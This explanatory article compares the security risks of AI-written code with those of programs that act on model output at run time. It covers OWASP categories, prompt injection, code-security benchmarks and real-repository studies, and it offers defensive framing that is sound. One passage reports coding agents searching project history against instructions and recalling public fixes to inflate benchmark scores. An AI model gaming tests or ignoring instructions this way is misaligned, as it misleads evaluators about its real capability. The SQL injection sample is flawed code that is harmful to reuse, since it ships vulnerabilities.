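# Risks of code written by AI and risks of code that runs AI

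## What are the two risks, and how do they differ?

Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce code as well as prose. Software now depends on them in two ways. A developer can use a model to write part of a program, or build a program that calls a model while it runs and acts on its output. Both can lead to the same harm, such as deleted records or a stranger reading private data, but in different ways.

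Development-time risk is the risk that AI-written code contains a flaw or backdoor when people merge it into a codebase and ship it. AI-written code is source code that a model produced and people keep in the codebase, the stored source text from which developers build a program. The finished program may or may not use a model itself. Runtime risk is the risk that a running program does harm because it acts on runtime model output, which is text, code or commands that a model produces while the program is in use.

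In the second case, "code that runs AI" is a loose name for a program that acts on a model's output, such as a customer-service tool that pays out the refunds a model proposes. It does not include the numerical libraries and servers that turn a prompt into an answer. Those have their own security problems, which are a separate subject.

### Basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in code that someone can exploit, whatever its author intended. A backdoor is a vulnerability or hidden function that someone put there on purpose. A reader may not be able to tell which one they are looking at from the source code, since a missing check looks the same whether its author forgot it or left it out deliberately. Researchers therefore study intent by experiment. A sabotage evaluation tests whether a model can, or does, deliberately undermine the work people give it. These are separate findings, because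 a model might be able to hide a backdoor but never do so. A model's propensity is what it tends to do when it has the opportunity.

Developers usually submit a change to a codebase as a pull request, a proposal to merge it. In code review, other people or tools examine the proposal before the change is merged. One such tool, static analysis, checks source code for known kinds of flaws without running it.

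Other terms apply mainly to programs that are already running. An agent is a model that works in a loop, using tools such as a command line or a browser to pursue a task. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach or change. Prompt injection is text in the material a model reads that the model mistakes for instructions. This can happen because the model receives its instructions and that material as one stream of text. Nate Lee and Laura Voicu make this point in *Securing LLM Backed Systems* (2024), a guide from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and add that a model has no built-in boundary between code and data.

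### One expense tool, built twice

Suppose a company has an expense tool that answers questions such as "How much did this team spend in May?" The tool gets the figures from a database by sending it a query, a short instruction in a language such as SQL.

In version A, a developer once asked a model to write the query. A colleague reviewed it, and the same query has served every question since:

```
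SELECT SUM(amount) FROM expenses
WHERE team = ? AND month = ?
```

The program puts a team and a month in place of the two question marks. Nothing else ever changes.

Version B sends each question to a model and runs the query the model returns, rather than a stored one. This makes it more useful than version A, which can only give one team's total for one month. An employee can ask version B which team's taxi bills have risen fastest since spring, even though nobody planned for that question. For the May question, the two versions may well send the database the same two-line query.

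Those two lines add up any team's spending for whoever asks. If the company wants employees to see only their own team's figures, and no other part of the program enforces that, the query contains a vulnerability. A reviewer could easily miss it because the arithmetic is right.

In version A, the decision about what to ask the database was made before release, and the developers could spend an afternoon or a month on it. In version B, a new decision is made after release for every question, in the seconds before the answer. In *Ways of Applying Artificial Intelligence in Software Engineering*, Feldt, de Oliveira Neto and Torkar (2018) gave this as one reason to rate runtime uses of AI as the riskiest, because people have less time to analyse what the AI produced or to step in, and mistakes are harder to reverse once a product is out.

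The timing also determines what a reviewer can read. Anyone with access to the codebase can study version A's query, try it on invented data and run static analysis on it before approving the exact text that will run. In version B, only the lines that send the question to the model and pass the answer to the database are fixed. A reviewer can see from those lines that the answer goes straight to the database. But the query doesn't exist until somebody asks a question, and a log contains only queries that have already run.

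Anyone who wanted to influence version A's query had to do it before the merge. The developer who wrote the prompt and the company that trained the model both had that chance. *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* (Ji, Jun and colleagues, 2024) adds that an outside attacker could plant malicious code in the public repositories that supply training data, or hide instructions in a web page that a coding model consults. After the merge, an employee with a question supplies only two values.

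In version B, the employee's whole question goes to the model. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of security risks, likens this to giving users indirect access to functions they would not otherwise have. In one scenario from OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, which is very close to version B, a user of a chat feature asks for a query that deletes every table, and the program runs it unchecked. Other people may influence the output too. If the program shows the model some expense records as examples, anyone who can type a description into an expense claim can put text in front of the model. The model's supplier can also change the output by replacing the model with a newer one.

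Suppose that both versions let employees see figures they should not. Version A does so every time, for every team. As Lee and Voicu point out, software without a model follows fixed rules, so the same input gives the same output as long as the rules stay the same. A tester who asks for another team's total will find the flaw at the first attempt, and so will an attacker. Version B may restrict its queries properly most of the time and fail occasionally, partly by chance. Ji and colleagues, writing about experiments on code generation, list the randomness of models and their developers' unannounced changes to them among the things that make the security of generated code hard to measure. A model generated version A's query too, but the query stopped varying once somebody saved it, whereas version B generates a new query for each question. Even a model that always gave the same answer to the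 same words would still receive questions worded in new ways. A hundred correct answers from version B are therefore evidence that its failure is uncommon, but the next question could still trigger it. Version A's failure is not necessarily milder, because it exposes every team until someone notices.

To repair version A, a developer adds a condition to the query, and a colleague reviews the change before release. One test confirms the repair, which holds until somebody edits the query again. The developer can also search the codebase for other queries with the same omission. Version B has no fixed query to correct. The company can reword the instructions that accompany each question or switch to another model, and either may make the failure rarer. It can also change the program around the model, for example by connecting to the database through an account that can read only the asker's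 own team. Then no query the model writes can read another team's data. This is a repair to ordinary fixed code, and it follows the Cloud Security Alliance guide's principle that decisions about who may do what should always be made outside the model. However, it doesn't prevent the model from writing a query that totals the wrong month.

### Four combinations

Who wrote a program and whether it calls a model are separate facts. The expense tool could take any of four forms, since either a person or an AI could have written it, and it may or may not call a model.

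| | No model at run time | Model at run time |
|---|---|---|
| **People wrote the code** | A developer writes the stored query by hand. Neither risk. | People write a program that asks a model for each query. Runtime risk. |
| **A model wrote the code** | Version A. Development-time risk. | A model writes the program that asks a model for each query. Both risks. |

"Neither risk" refers only to risks from AI. Software in the top left cell can still contain vulnerabilities and backdoors written by people, and that cell covers nearly all software from before these models existed. Version B could belong in either right-hand cell, because its description leaves out who wrote the program around the model.

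The two risks can combine in the bottom right cell. Suppose the design calls for a read-only database account, but the model that wrote the surrounding program used an administrator's account and the reviewer missed it. Months later, a different model answers an oddly worded question with a query that deletes records. The database would have refused that query from a read-only account, and if the program had run only fixed, harmless queries, the administrator's account might have gone unnoticed for years. The loss required both a development-time failure and a runtime failure, so an investigator who looked for a single cause would miss one of them. Agents can bring the two risks even closer together, since a single agent may write code and run commands during the same task.

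Whether a piece of text counts as AI-written code or runtime output depends on what people do with it after the model produces it. If version B's developers notice that everyone asks the May question, copy one of the model's queries into the codebase and review it, that query becomes AI-written code. Many programs also save time and money by storing recent answers in a cache. If version B reuses a cached query that nobody has read, the case falls between the two versions. Its failures will repeat, as version A's do, but the query still came from whatever the first asker typed. Lee and Voicu warn of a related attack, in which somebody manipulates the answer to a common question and the cache then serves it to everyone else. The cached query is still runtime output by the definition above because, although its text is fixed, nobody reviewed it or put it in the codebase.

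### Earlier versions of the distinction

Feldt and his co-authors made a similar distinction in 2018, well before chatbots wrote much code. They sorted uses of AI in software engineering by where the AI is applied. At the process level, AI helps with development without directly changing the code, for instance by choosing which tests to run. At the product level, it changes the source code, as in automatic bug repair. At the runtime level, it affects the system after release. Version A is a product-level use and version B is a runtime one. If a use fits two levels, they advised classifying it at the riskier one. They also suggested that a company new to a technique start at the lower levels and with little automation.

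They draw the boundary differently in one respect. Their main examples of runtime use are systems that learn and alter themselves while running, and they would put an unchanging neural network that a company ships inside a product at the product level. By the definitions above, a program that acts on such a network's output carries runtime risk whether or not the network is still learning. They also argue for their ranking of the levels by risk but did not measure those risks. They evaluated the scheme by classifying 15 workshop papers, which tests whether the categories are usable but could not have shown that runtime uses do more damage.

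OWASP draws a slightly different distinction, which is better known among security staff. In its 2025 list, improper output handling concerns what a program does with a model's output before passing it to other components, while overreliance concerns depending too much on the output's accuracy and appropriateness. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man, a government body, describes overreliance as a matter of people trusting the output and improper output handling as a technical matter. An earlier edition of the OWASP list put insecure code suggested by a model under overreliance (*LLM09*), and gave the example of a development team that trusts a model's suggestions too much. On that reading, a careless review of version A is overreliance, while version B's running whatever it receives is improper output handling.

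The match is not exact. A manager who believes a wrong total from version B is relying too much on a model at run time, even though the codebase contains no AI-written code. The 2025 edition of OWASP's list folded overreliance into a broader entry, *LLM09:2025 Misinformation*, which covers both unsafe code generation and chatbots that misinform airline passengers. The same edition also includes AI-written code under improper output handling, where the last scenario is a software company whose developers use a model to write code, a development-time risk.

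OWASP (2026) drew another boundary in its new edition, published in August. According to the security vendor Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the list now covers the model as a component inside an application, and a companion list covers the model as an actor, with tools it can call and memory it carries between sessions. Both lists largely concern the runtime side. Version B as described is a component; if it could also approve claims and email the staff who made them, it would be closer to an actor. Invicti's account of the misinformation entry groups model output that generates production code with output that drives tool calls, so the 2026 edition does not seem to separate the two risks any more clearly. AI-written code also appears on OWASP's older list for ordinary web applications. According to Stack Overflow's *Making the OWASP Top Ten in the vibe code era* (2026), the 2025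 edition of that list added "vibe coding", the practice of accepting a model's code with little or no reading, as an item to be aware of. This placement makes sense because version A, once shipped, is an ordinary web application.

Ji and her co-authors, writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, describe three categories of risk that partly overlap with the distinction between development-time and runtime risk. The categories are models that generate insecure code, models that are themselves open to attack and manipulation, and downstream effects, such as today's flawed code becoming training data for later models. All three concern models that generate code, so they mostly subdivide development-time risk. The second category also includes some runtime risk, as Ji and her co-authors warn that a coding model with broad access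 to a company's internal systems gives attackers another way in. They mostly do not cover tools like version B, whose users want a figure and never see any code.

Both versions execute text written by a model, and version A's database may run that text thousands of times a day. The difference is that version B runs it before anyone has had a chance to read it. *LLMs Writing Code?* (Rempe, 2025), a post for the Cloud Security Alliance, calls it "powerful" to let a model write code and "dangerous" to let it execute code, but this contrast leaves out the fact that merged code executes too. Rempe's own list of dangers begins with models that produce insecure code, which is a fault in the writing. The post's remedies include human approval before the program runs code that modifies data or could destroy it. That rule would give version B's riskiest queries some of the review that version A had.

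The closest match is the *Vibe-Coding Risk Radar* by the software architect Ralf D. Müller, which began as a way to decide how much checking AI-written code needs. It rates the code on five dimensions: the type of code, the safety of the programming language, where the code will run, how sensitive its data are, and how far a failure would spread. The worst of the five ratings sets the tier. Tier 1 requires only automated checks, Tier 3 requires human review, and Tier 4 requires independent verification and severe restrictions on the use of AI.

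Müller then found a gap in the scheme. The update, *Your chatbot can run rm -rf. Your linter has no idea* (`rm -rf` deletes files, and a linter is a simple static analysis tool), states that "Build-time risk and runtime risk are not the same thing." It adds a separate rating for what a model does in the finished program. The levels run from L0 (no model), through classifying and generating text, to L3 (using tools) and L4 (working in autonomous loops or executing code). A program rated L3 must be at least Tier 3, and one rated L4 must be Tier 4, however harmless the code looks. Version A is L0. Version B would be at least L3, and L4 if a database query counts as code.

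Müller argues that linters, static analysis and code review cannot catch prompt injection that ends in an attacker running commands. They cannot catch the injected text, which does not exist at review time. But a reviewer can catch the design that makes the attack possible, because the source shows that the program runs whatever a model returns. The tiers also fit runtime risk imperfectly because they were built around AI-written code. A Tier 4 limit on AI authorship would do little for a hand-written program that gives a model access to the command line. Müller acknowledges this imperfect fit by referring readers to other frameworks, including OWASP's, for runtime risks.

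## How often does AI-written code contain security flaws in tests?

In tests published in 2026, the share of secure answers ranges from about 12% to more than 80%. Much of that range comes from how researchers choose the tasks and judge the answers, and differences between models explain only part of it.

Each test begins with a programming task that can be completed safely or unsafely. The researchers describe what the code should do, usually without mentioning security, and a model writes an answer, which is then checked for flaws. Static analysis takes the least effort, because a tool can check thousands of answers for known insecure patterns. A working exploit is stronger evidence. To look for one, the researchers run the code with hostile input and see whether it does something it should not. An expert can also read the code and notice flaws that no tool looks for, but experts are slow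 and may disagree.

The expense tool can illustrate a safe and an unsafe answer. Suppose the task is to total the spending of a team whose name the user types. A model could join the name to the rest of the query:

```
query = "SELECT SUM(amount) FROM expenses WHERE team = '" + team + "'"
db.execute(query)
```

Or it could keep the two apart, as version A did:

```
query = "SELECT SUM(amount) FROM expenses WHERE team = ?"
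db.execute(query, [team])
```

Both versions give the right total for a team called Sales. The first fails for a team called Children's Books, because the database reads the apostrophe as the end of the name and tries to read the rest as part of the command. Someone who understood this could type text that changes the query, a flaw called SQL injection. The second version is a parameterised query, which sends the command and the name separately, so the database never treats the name as a command. A static analysis tool can tell the two versions apart from the source code alone, but both would pass a test that only checked the total for Sales.

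Pearce and colleagues ran the best-known early test of this kind in 2021. They gave GitHub Copilot, one of the first widely used coding assistants, 89 scenarios covering 18 kinds of flaw. *Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) recounts that about 40% of Copilot's suggestions contained a vulnerability. The version tested is now several generations old, but later researchers have reused the test's scenarios and general design.

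### Veracode's series

Veracode, which sells tools for finding vulnerabilities in code, has repeated one such test since July 2025. It has a commercial interest in the result because a high failure rate gives people a reason to buy its tools. But it has described its method in enough detail for outsiders to see what the numbers measure.

Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) tests models on 80 tasks, five for each combination of four kinds of flaw and four programming languages (Python, JavaScript, C# and Java). Each task is a function with part of its body missing and a comment describing what the missing part should do. The model receives only that function and an instruction to fill the gap. If the result compiles, Veracode's static analysis tool checks it for the flaw the task targets. The pass rate is the share of tasks in which the tool finds no such flaw.

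The average pass rate was about 55% in the first report in 2025 and still 55% in Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026). In summer 2026 it was 56% across 11 recent models. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 68%, and six models scored between 50% and 53%. Meanwhile, the share of answers that compile has risen from about half in 2023 to nearly all now.

In October 2026, Veracode tested 18 models and reported an average of 62%. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, compared the pass rates for each kind of flaw with those from the summer:

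| Kind of flaw | What goes wrong | Summer 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | The code protects data with a method that is known to be breakable | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | A user's text becomes part of a database command | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | A user's text becomes active code in a web page | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | A user's text enters a log unfiltered, where it can forge entries | 12% | 12.6% |

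The average pass rate depends heavily on which flaws Veracode tested. In the summer figures, cross-site scripting and log injection account for about 85% of all failures. The average would have been about 85% if Veracode had tested only SQL injection and weak cryptography, and about 14% if it had tested only the other two.

Veracode attributes the gap to how much a model needs to know about the rest of the program. A parameterised query is always the safer choice, whatever data passes through it, so a model can learn to use one by habit. To decide whether text needs cleaning before it goes into a log, a programmer has to know whether it came from a user and what other parts of the program have done to it. Veracode calls the models' failure to work this out an "architectural limitation", but its test can't establish that, because it provides only one function, and even a human expert couldn't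 trace where the data came from with only that. Some of these failures would also be harmless in a real program, where an earlier step might already have removed the dangerous characters.

The October gain is also hard to interpret. Veracode (2026) announced that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol had set a joint record of 73%, above a previous high of 68%. However, Veracode (2025) had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini, so the best score has risen by only one point in a year. The average has risen more, but Vonk points out that it covers a different and larger set of models, so the increase doesn't show that any particular model improved.

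Vonk also found that the four kinds of flaw in the October results average only 50.4%, and the four languages 52.9%, well below the headline figure of 62%. Vonk suggests that Veracode may have weighted the tasks differently, but that would not explain the gap if Veracode kept its published design, which has 20 tasks for each kind of flaw and 20 for each language. The summer report has a similar mismatch. It gives averages of 52% for general-purpose models and 51% for specialised coding models but an overall average of 56%, which would be impossible if all three figures covered the same models. The breakdowns therefore probably include the many older models from earlier rounds, while the headline figure covers only the newest. In that case, the newest models may have improved at avoiding cross-site scripting by much more than three points, because adding 18 new models to many older ones changes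 the average only slightly.

### Tests in real codebases

A coding agent can read a whole project, run programs and revise its answer, which is quite unlike filling a gap in one function. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark that tests agents in that setting. Each task is to add a feature to a real open-source project, and the researchers chose features that human programmers had originally implemented with vulnerable code. For example, one task is to add a repository-copying method to GitPython, a library for working with code repositories. The agent receives the project and a description of the feature. One set of tests then checks whether the feature works, and another checks whether it has the original vulnerability.

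In a paper presented at a 2026 conference, Zhao and colleagues tested coding agents on 186 tasks covering 79 kinds of flaw. An agent running Claude 4 Sonnet solved 11.8% of them both correctly and securely. Of the agents' solutions that worked, 79.3% were insecure. An earlier version of the paper, *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), used 200 tasks and gave similar figures for the same model, with 61% of solutions working and 10.5% secure.

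These rates are low partly because SusVibes consists of tasks that people got wrong, so its features are unusually easy to build insecurely. People would score zero on the same tasks because of this selection, so the results don't show that agents do worse than people. But SusVibes gives models the surrounding code, which Veracode's test doesn't, and they still missed most of the flaws.

In July 2026, Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report, a research organisation, published results for four models newer than Claude 4 Sonnet: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Kabanov tested them on SusVibes and on CyberSecEval, an older benchmark of short pieces of code, and could compare the CyberSecEval results with those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023. The security company Checkmarx initiated and paid for the study. According to Checkmarx's *Capability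 Without Security*, The Weather Report kept full control of the choice of benchmarks and models, the analysis and the conclusions.

Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* that the models produced working code 83% to 95% of the time, compared with 44% to 61% for an earlier generation. Lagonsin writes that 24% to 36% of all answers were both working and secure, while Checkmarx gives the same figures as a share of the working code. On either reading, more than half of the working solutions contained the flaw the task was meant to expose.

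The most recent result concerns Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026. A week later, the security vendor Endor Labs published *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*. SecPass is the share of the agent's solutions that passed the security tests, and FuncPass is the share that worked. Fable 5.1 had the same security score, and the two shared first place on Endor Labs' leaderboard, which uses tasks from SusVibes. The best models of autumn 2026 pass almost three-quarters of Veracode's tasks, but little more than a third of the leaderboard's tasks, which are set in real codebases.

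Scores on real vulnerabilities can be too high because the correct fixes are public. Endor Labs removed 63 of Fable 5.2's solutions after finding that the model had recalled the actual fixes from its training data. Agents can also look the fixes up. Endor Labs' *Is AI coding safe* describes agents that searched a project's stored history despite instructions not to. Endor Labs' *Recall not reasoning* reports that this sort of cheating and errors in the company's own scoring had inflated some early results, especially those of Claude Opus 4.8. After the corrections, agents were still much better at making features work than at making them secure.

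### Why the rates differ so much

Results depend heavily on the choice of tasks, even within a single study. Flood (2026), in *The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code*, gave 730 prompts in 27 programming languages to 27 models and coding applications for IOActive, a security consultancy. Automatic detectors scored each answer as secure, partly secure or vulnerable. The average score was 58.9%, close to Veracode's, but scores were 100% for some memory errors and 23.3% for the configuration of containers, the packages in which companies often run software on servers. The report should be read with some caution because its figures don't always agree. For example, it gives the share of vulnerable Python code as 43.4% in one place and 33.7% in another.

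The choice of tasks can also affect how serious the flaws look. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) tested seven GPT-4o-era tools on 81 Python tasks derived from Pearce's scenarios. It found vulnerabilities in every tool's code and rated most of them critical or high in severity. However, 11 of the 12 kinds of flaw that the tasks were meant to elicit already carried one of those two ratings, so a model that failed at random would also have produced mostly severe flaws.

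The method of checking the code may matter even more. Blain and Noiseux, the founders of the company Cobalt AI, collected 3,500 answers from seven models, and their own tool flagged 55.8% of them as vulnerable. On a smaller set of 250 files, it flagged 64.8%, while two widely used static analysis tools together flagged 7.6% of the same files.

Much of that disagreement concerns a single pattern. A program written in C often calculates how much memory to reserve for a list by multiplying the number of items by the size of each. If the result is too large for the computer to store, it wraps round to a small number, and the program reserves too little memory. Cobalt's tool uses a mathematical solver to prove that some number of items would cause this. Blain and Noiseux treat such a proof as showing that the flaw is exploitable, and they criticise other tools for missing it. They also triggered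 six of seven selected findings, of various kinds, in prepared test programs. But the solver's proof doesn't show that the finished program would accept a list that long, and it assumes 32-bit arithmetic. Most current computers do this multiplication with 64 bits, so the result for the same number of items wouldn't wrap round. The 64.8% therefore probably includes many cases that nobody could exploit in practice, while the 7.6% leaves out some real flaws.

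An AI reviewer can also produce misleading counts. In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Kahn and Hastings (2026) had three chatbots write three office scripts each, then asked Claude Code to list up to five vulnerabilities per script. It listed five for every script, 45 in total. They concluded that the chatbots were about equally insecure, partly because of these equal counts, but the limit would have hidden any difference in the number of flaws.

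The prompts in most of these tests don't include a request for secure code, on the reasoning that programmers often leave it out too. Adding a simple request helps only a little. In Kabanov's study, telling the models to follow good security practice raised the share of secure, working solutions in real codebases by 1 to 8 percentage points. Blain and Noiseux found that similar instructions cut the share of flagged answers from 64.8% to 60.8%. In Flood's tests, such instructions improved the results of Anthropic's models by 5 to 7 points but made those of most of the small open models worse.

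Lack of knowledge does not seem to be the main reason models write insecure code. When Blain and Noiseux asked models to review 89 pieces of their own vulnerable code for security, the models identified 70 as vulnerable. Kabanov found cases in which a model named the right defence in its planning notes and then wrote code without it. This suggests that a separate security step should help more than a reminder, and in Kabanov's study it did. When the models had to analyse possible attacks in writing before coding, the share of secure and working solutions rose to between 43% and 49%. Adding a security review afterwards raised it to between 47% and 56%, but took four to five times as much computing. Asking the models to reason harder without these steps did not improve security and halved the number of working solutions.

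The software around a model also affects its score, for the same reason. Flood scored Claude Opus 4.6 at 55.9% when it answered prompts directly and at 63.4% when it worked through Claude Code. GPT-5.4 scored 59.5% directly and 78.7% in OpenAI's Codex application, or 83.8% with added security instructions. An application can inspect and revise its work before submitting it, whereas a model that answers directly gets one attempt. Agents still score low in SusVibes, where the tasks are much harder.

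In Flood's ranking, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 57.2%, slightly more than Claude Opus 4.6 did when it answered directly, even though GPT-3.5 Turbo dates from 2023. This may be because the detectors score security but not usefulness. Code that does less has fewer places where something can go wrong, so a weak model may look safer than a strong one. Veracode acknowledges that a model could avoid SQL injection in its test by leaving out the query, but it checked a small sample by hand and found that this was extremely rare. SusVibes avoids the problem by requiring that the feature work.

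### Invented package names

Programs routinely download packages, which are ready-made pieces of code, from public collections. Models sometimes write code that calls for a package that doesn't exist. Human programmers misspell the names of real packages, but they rarely invent a plausible name and rely on it.

When a model names a package that doesn't exist, the download fails, which is just a bug. It becomes a security problem if someone notices which names models tend to invent, registers one of them and publishes malicious code under it. The download then succeeds, and the developer gets no warning. Spracklen and colleagues (2024) made the first large measurement of the problem in *We Have a Package for You!*. They had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code and checked whether the packages named in them existed. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages named by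 commercial models were invented, as were 21.7% of those named by open models. The researchers also reran a sample of the prompts that had produced invented names, ten times each, and in 43% of cases the same invented name came back every time. This repetition helps attackers, who need to predict the name.

Those models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are out of date. An agent that installs packages as it works will also discover many invented package names when the installation fails, but it will not discover the dangerous ones that way, because somebody has already registered them. None of the tests described above would reliably catch this flaw either. The line of code that loads a malicious package looks like any other, so a reviewer has to check the name against a list of packages that the company trusts.

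### What a 56% pass rate does not mean

Veracode's 56% pass rate implies a 44% failure rate only for tasks like those in its test. Veracode chose all 80 tasks because they can go wrong, and most code offers no such opportunity. The test therefore doesn't support the claim in Veracode's spring update that "nearly half of all AI-generated code contains known security vulnerabilities" when nobody asks for security. Suppose a model writes 1,000 functions for a company, and 100 of them involve a choice like those in the test. At Veracode's average rate, 44 of the 1,000 would contain a flaw, which is 4.4%.

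Not all 44 flaws would be exploitable in the shipped product. Veracode tested models without the tools, safeguards or human review that a company might use, so some of the flaws would be removed before release. Others would be in code that outsiders can't reach. A static analysis tool detects dangerous patterns, but someone would still have to show that an attacker could exploit them.

In other respects the figure may be too favourable, because an attacker often needs only one flaw and a program usually contains many functions. If a program had five of these choices and each had a 56% chance of being safe, independently of the others, the program would have only about a 6% chance of avoiding all five flaws. In practice the choices are not independent, since a model that uses parameterised queries once will probably do so again, but the risk is still higher for a whole program than for one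 function.

Veracode also tests for only four kinds of flaw, and checks each task for only one of them. Version A of the expense tool would pass Veracode's test for SQL injection because its query is parameterised, even though that query lets any employee see what every other team has spent.

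## Is AI-written code less secure than human code in real projects?

The most careful comparison so far is *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). It found that AI-written code in public projects triggered fewer static analysis warnings per line than human code from the same projects, and about as many serious warnings per line. But the study could only include code that somebody had labelled as AI-written, and much AI-written code is unlabelled.

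A flaw rate for AI-written code means little without a rate for human code to compare it with. If a scan finds a weakness in 12% of a company's AI-written files, the AI may be helping if the same scan finds one in 20% of the files that staff wrote by hand, but it may be doing harm if the scan finds one in only 5% of them. The two sets of files also have to be alike, since a file that checks passwords has more ways to go wrong than one that draws a chart. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) notes that benchmarks typically analyse AI-written code without matched human code.

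### Who wrote the code?

A project's history shows who submitted each change, but that person may not have written it. Programmers save their changes in batches called commits, usually with a tool called Git, which stores a name, an email address and a message with each commit. Some coding agents add a line naming themselves as co-author. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) used records like these to collect the work of five AI assistants from more than 6,000 repositories on GitHub, a site that hosts code.

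These records are reliable only if people and tools fill them in accurately. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) points out that Git's records are self-declared and that a tool can have the same name as a person. Many projects also keep a file of instructions for coding agents, which suggests that the project uses agents but doesn't prove that an agent wrote any particular line.

Statistical detectors classify code by its style, so they don't need a label showing that AI wrote it. However, they can bias a security comparison. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*, a university news item from April 2026, lists error handling among the habits that distinguish AI-written code. Bad error handling can itself be a security weakness, so a detector that relied on it would select code partly by the property being compared.

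Code often has no single author. A developer may accept ten lines from a model, rewrite three of them and paste the result into an older function. Mao and colleagues therefore distinguish AI-generated code, which comes entirely from a model, from AI-involved code, which people and models both helped write. They wanted to study AI-generated code but accepted that they could only approximate it.

### Labelled code on GitHub

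Programmers sometimes mark AI-written code with a comment such as "generated by ChatGPT". For *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Schreiber and Tippe (2025) searched GitHub for such comments in February 2024. They collected 7,703 files in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, over 90% of them credited to ChatGPT, and then dropped 586 in which the search phrase wasn't in a comment. CodeQL, GitHub's static analysis tool, found at least one recognised type of weakness in 861 of the remaining 7,117 files, or 12.1%. The rate was 16% to 19% for Python, depending on the AI tool, and about 9% for JavaScript.

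Schreiber and Tippe had no human-written files for comparison, so we can't tell from their figures whether the AI tools made code more or less secure. They also counted everything below the comment as AI-written. In the flawed files, the first weakness was typically 43 lines below the comment, far enough that a person may have written some of the faulty lines. They also suspect that students and less experienced programmers are over-represented among the people who leave such comments.

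Mao and colleagues extended this method by searching for mentions of 11 AI tools instead of four and including code up to the end of 2025. They used written rules and a language model to remove files that mentioned an AI tool for another reason, such as a program that calls ChatGPT while it runs. That left 19,816 files. They then worked out which part of each file the comment described, assuming that a comment just above a function usually refers to that function. When they checked 100 functions and 100 whole files by hand, 87 functions and 98 files were correctly labelled.

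They then looked for up to two pieces of human code to match each AI-written piece, from the same repository and in the same language. The search started in the same folder, and the lengths normally had to be within 20% of each other. The human code also had to predate the repository's first known AI-assisted commit, to reduce the chance of unlabelled AI help. The researchers took it from a period when the project had reached a stable size, since a project's earliest code is often rough. They found matches for 36,855 functions and similar units, and for 7,471 whole files.

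CodeQL gave 10.04 alerts per thousand lines of AI-written code and 13.56 per thousand lines of human code. About 70% of this difference comes from the two most common kinds of alert in both groups, which flag code or values that the program never uses. Such code seldom gives an attacker a way in. These alerts made up 44.6% of the total for AI-written code and 51.0% for human code. High-risk alerts are more informative, and their rates were almost identical, at 0.514 per thousand lines for AI-written code and 0.52 for human code.

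The overall figures hide differences between programming languages:

| Language | All alerts per line | High-risk alerts per line |
|---|---|---|
| C | More in AI-written code | More in AI-written code |
| C# and JavaScript | Similar | More in AI-written code |
| Ruby | More in human code | More in AI-written code |
| TypeScript | More in human code | Similar |
| C++, Java and Python | More in human code | More in human code |

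The result for C agrees with an earlier laboratory comparison. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (Livshits, 2026) describes work by Chong and colleagues, who compared GPT-4o's answers to C programming exercises with human answers. The model's code had 11.2% more security issues in one set of exercises and 7.1% more in another, often because it left out checks on the size of data. C leaves such checks to the programmer, but that can't fully explain the result, because C++ largely does the same and Mao and colleagues found the opposite for C++. High-risk alerts are also rare, at about one per 2,000 lines, so the result for a less common language may depend on only a few of them.

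The kinds of flaw also differed somewhat. Human code had more passwords and keys written directly into it, and more alerts about programs that reveal information or fail to release resources. AI-written code had relatively more alerts about badly handled errors. Log injection was also among its most common weaknesses, which fits the models' very low pass rate for that flaw in Veracode's test.

Mao and colleagues suggest that AI-written code looks much better here than in the benchmarks because developers review and revise a model's suggestions before keeping them, whereas a benchmark scores the raw answer. Developers may also give AI the easier work. The AI-assisted commits were smaller than the human ones, and a smaller share of them came in the 30 days before a release (62%, against 69% of human commits). The matching controls for a function's length and location but not its difficulty,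 so AI-written code could have the same flaw rate as human code despite doing simpler jobs.

Labelling errors would also make the two groups look more alike than they are. About one in eight of the checked "AI-written" functions wasn't clearly AI-written, and some of the "human" code may have had AI help that nobody recorded. CodeQL can't detect every kind of flaw, and would miss the one in version A of the expense tool.

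In the commit histories, developers changed AI-assisted code more often over the following 90 days than the matched human code and were slightly more likely to submit a fix. This might mean the AI-assisted code had faults that CodeQL missed. But the human code came from deliberately chosen quiet periods, so fewer later changes would be likely anyway.

Few studies check large numbers of static analysis alerts by hand. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* did this for 2,315 pieces of C, C++ and C# code from DevGPT, a collection of developers' conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers ran several scanners, read each warning in context and confirmed 56 vulnerabilities in 48 files, about 2% of the total. They concluded that code from these models is about as likely to contain vulnerabilities as code from developers. This is weaker evidence than a matched comparison, because many of the pieces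 were incomplete and a conversation doesn't show whether the developer ever used the code. The 2% is compatible with Schreiber and Tippe's 12.1% because the two studies covered different languages and used different measures. The DevGPT study counted vulnerabilities confirmed by hand, while Schreiber and Tippe counted files in which CodeQL reported a recognised type of weakness.

### Experiments with programmers

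Experiments avoid the attribution problem because the researchers know who had an AI assistant. The two best known date from 2023 and used early OpenAI models that are now obsolete, so they are mainly of historical interest, but people still cite them on opposite sides of the argument.

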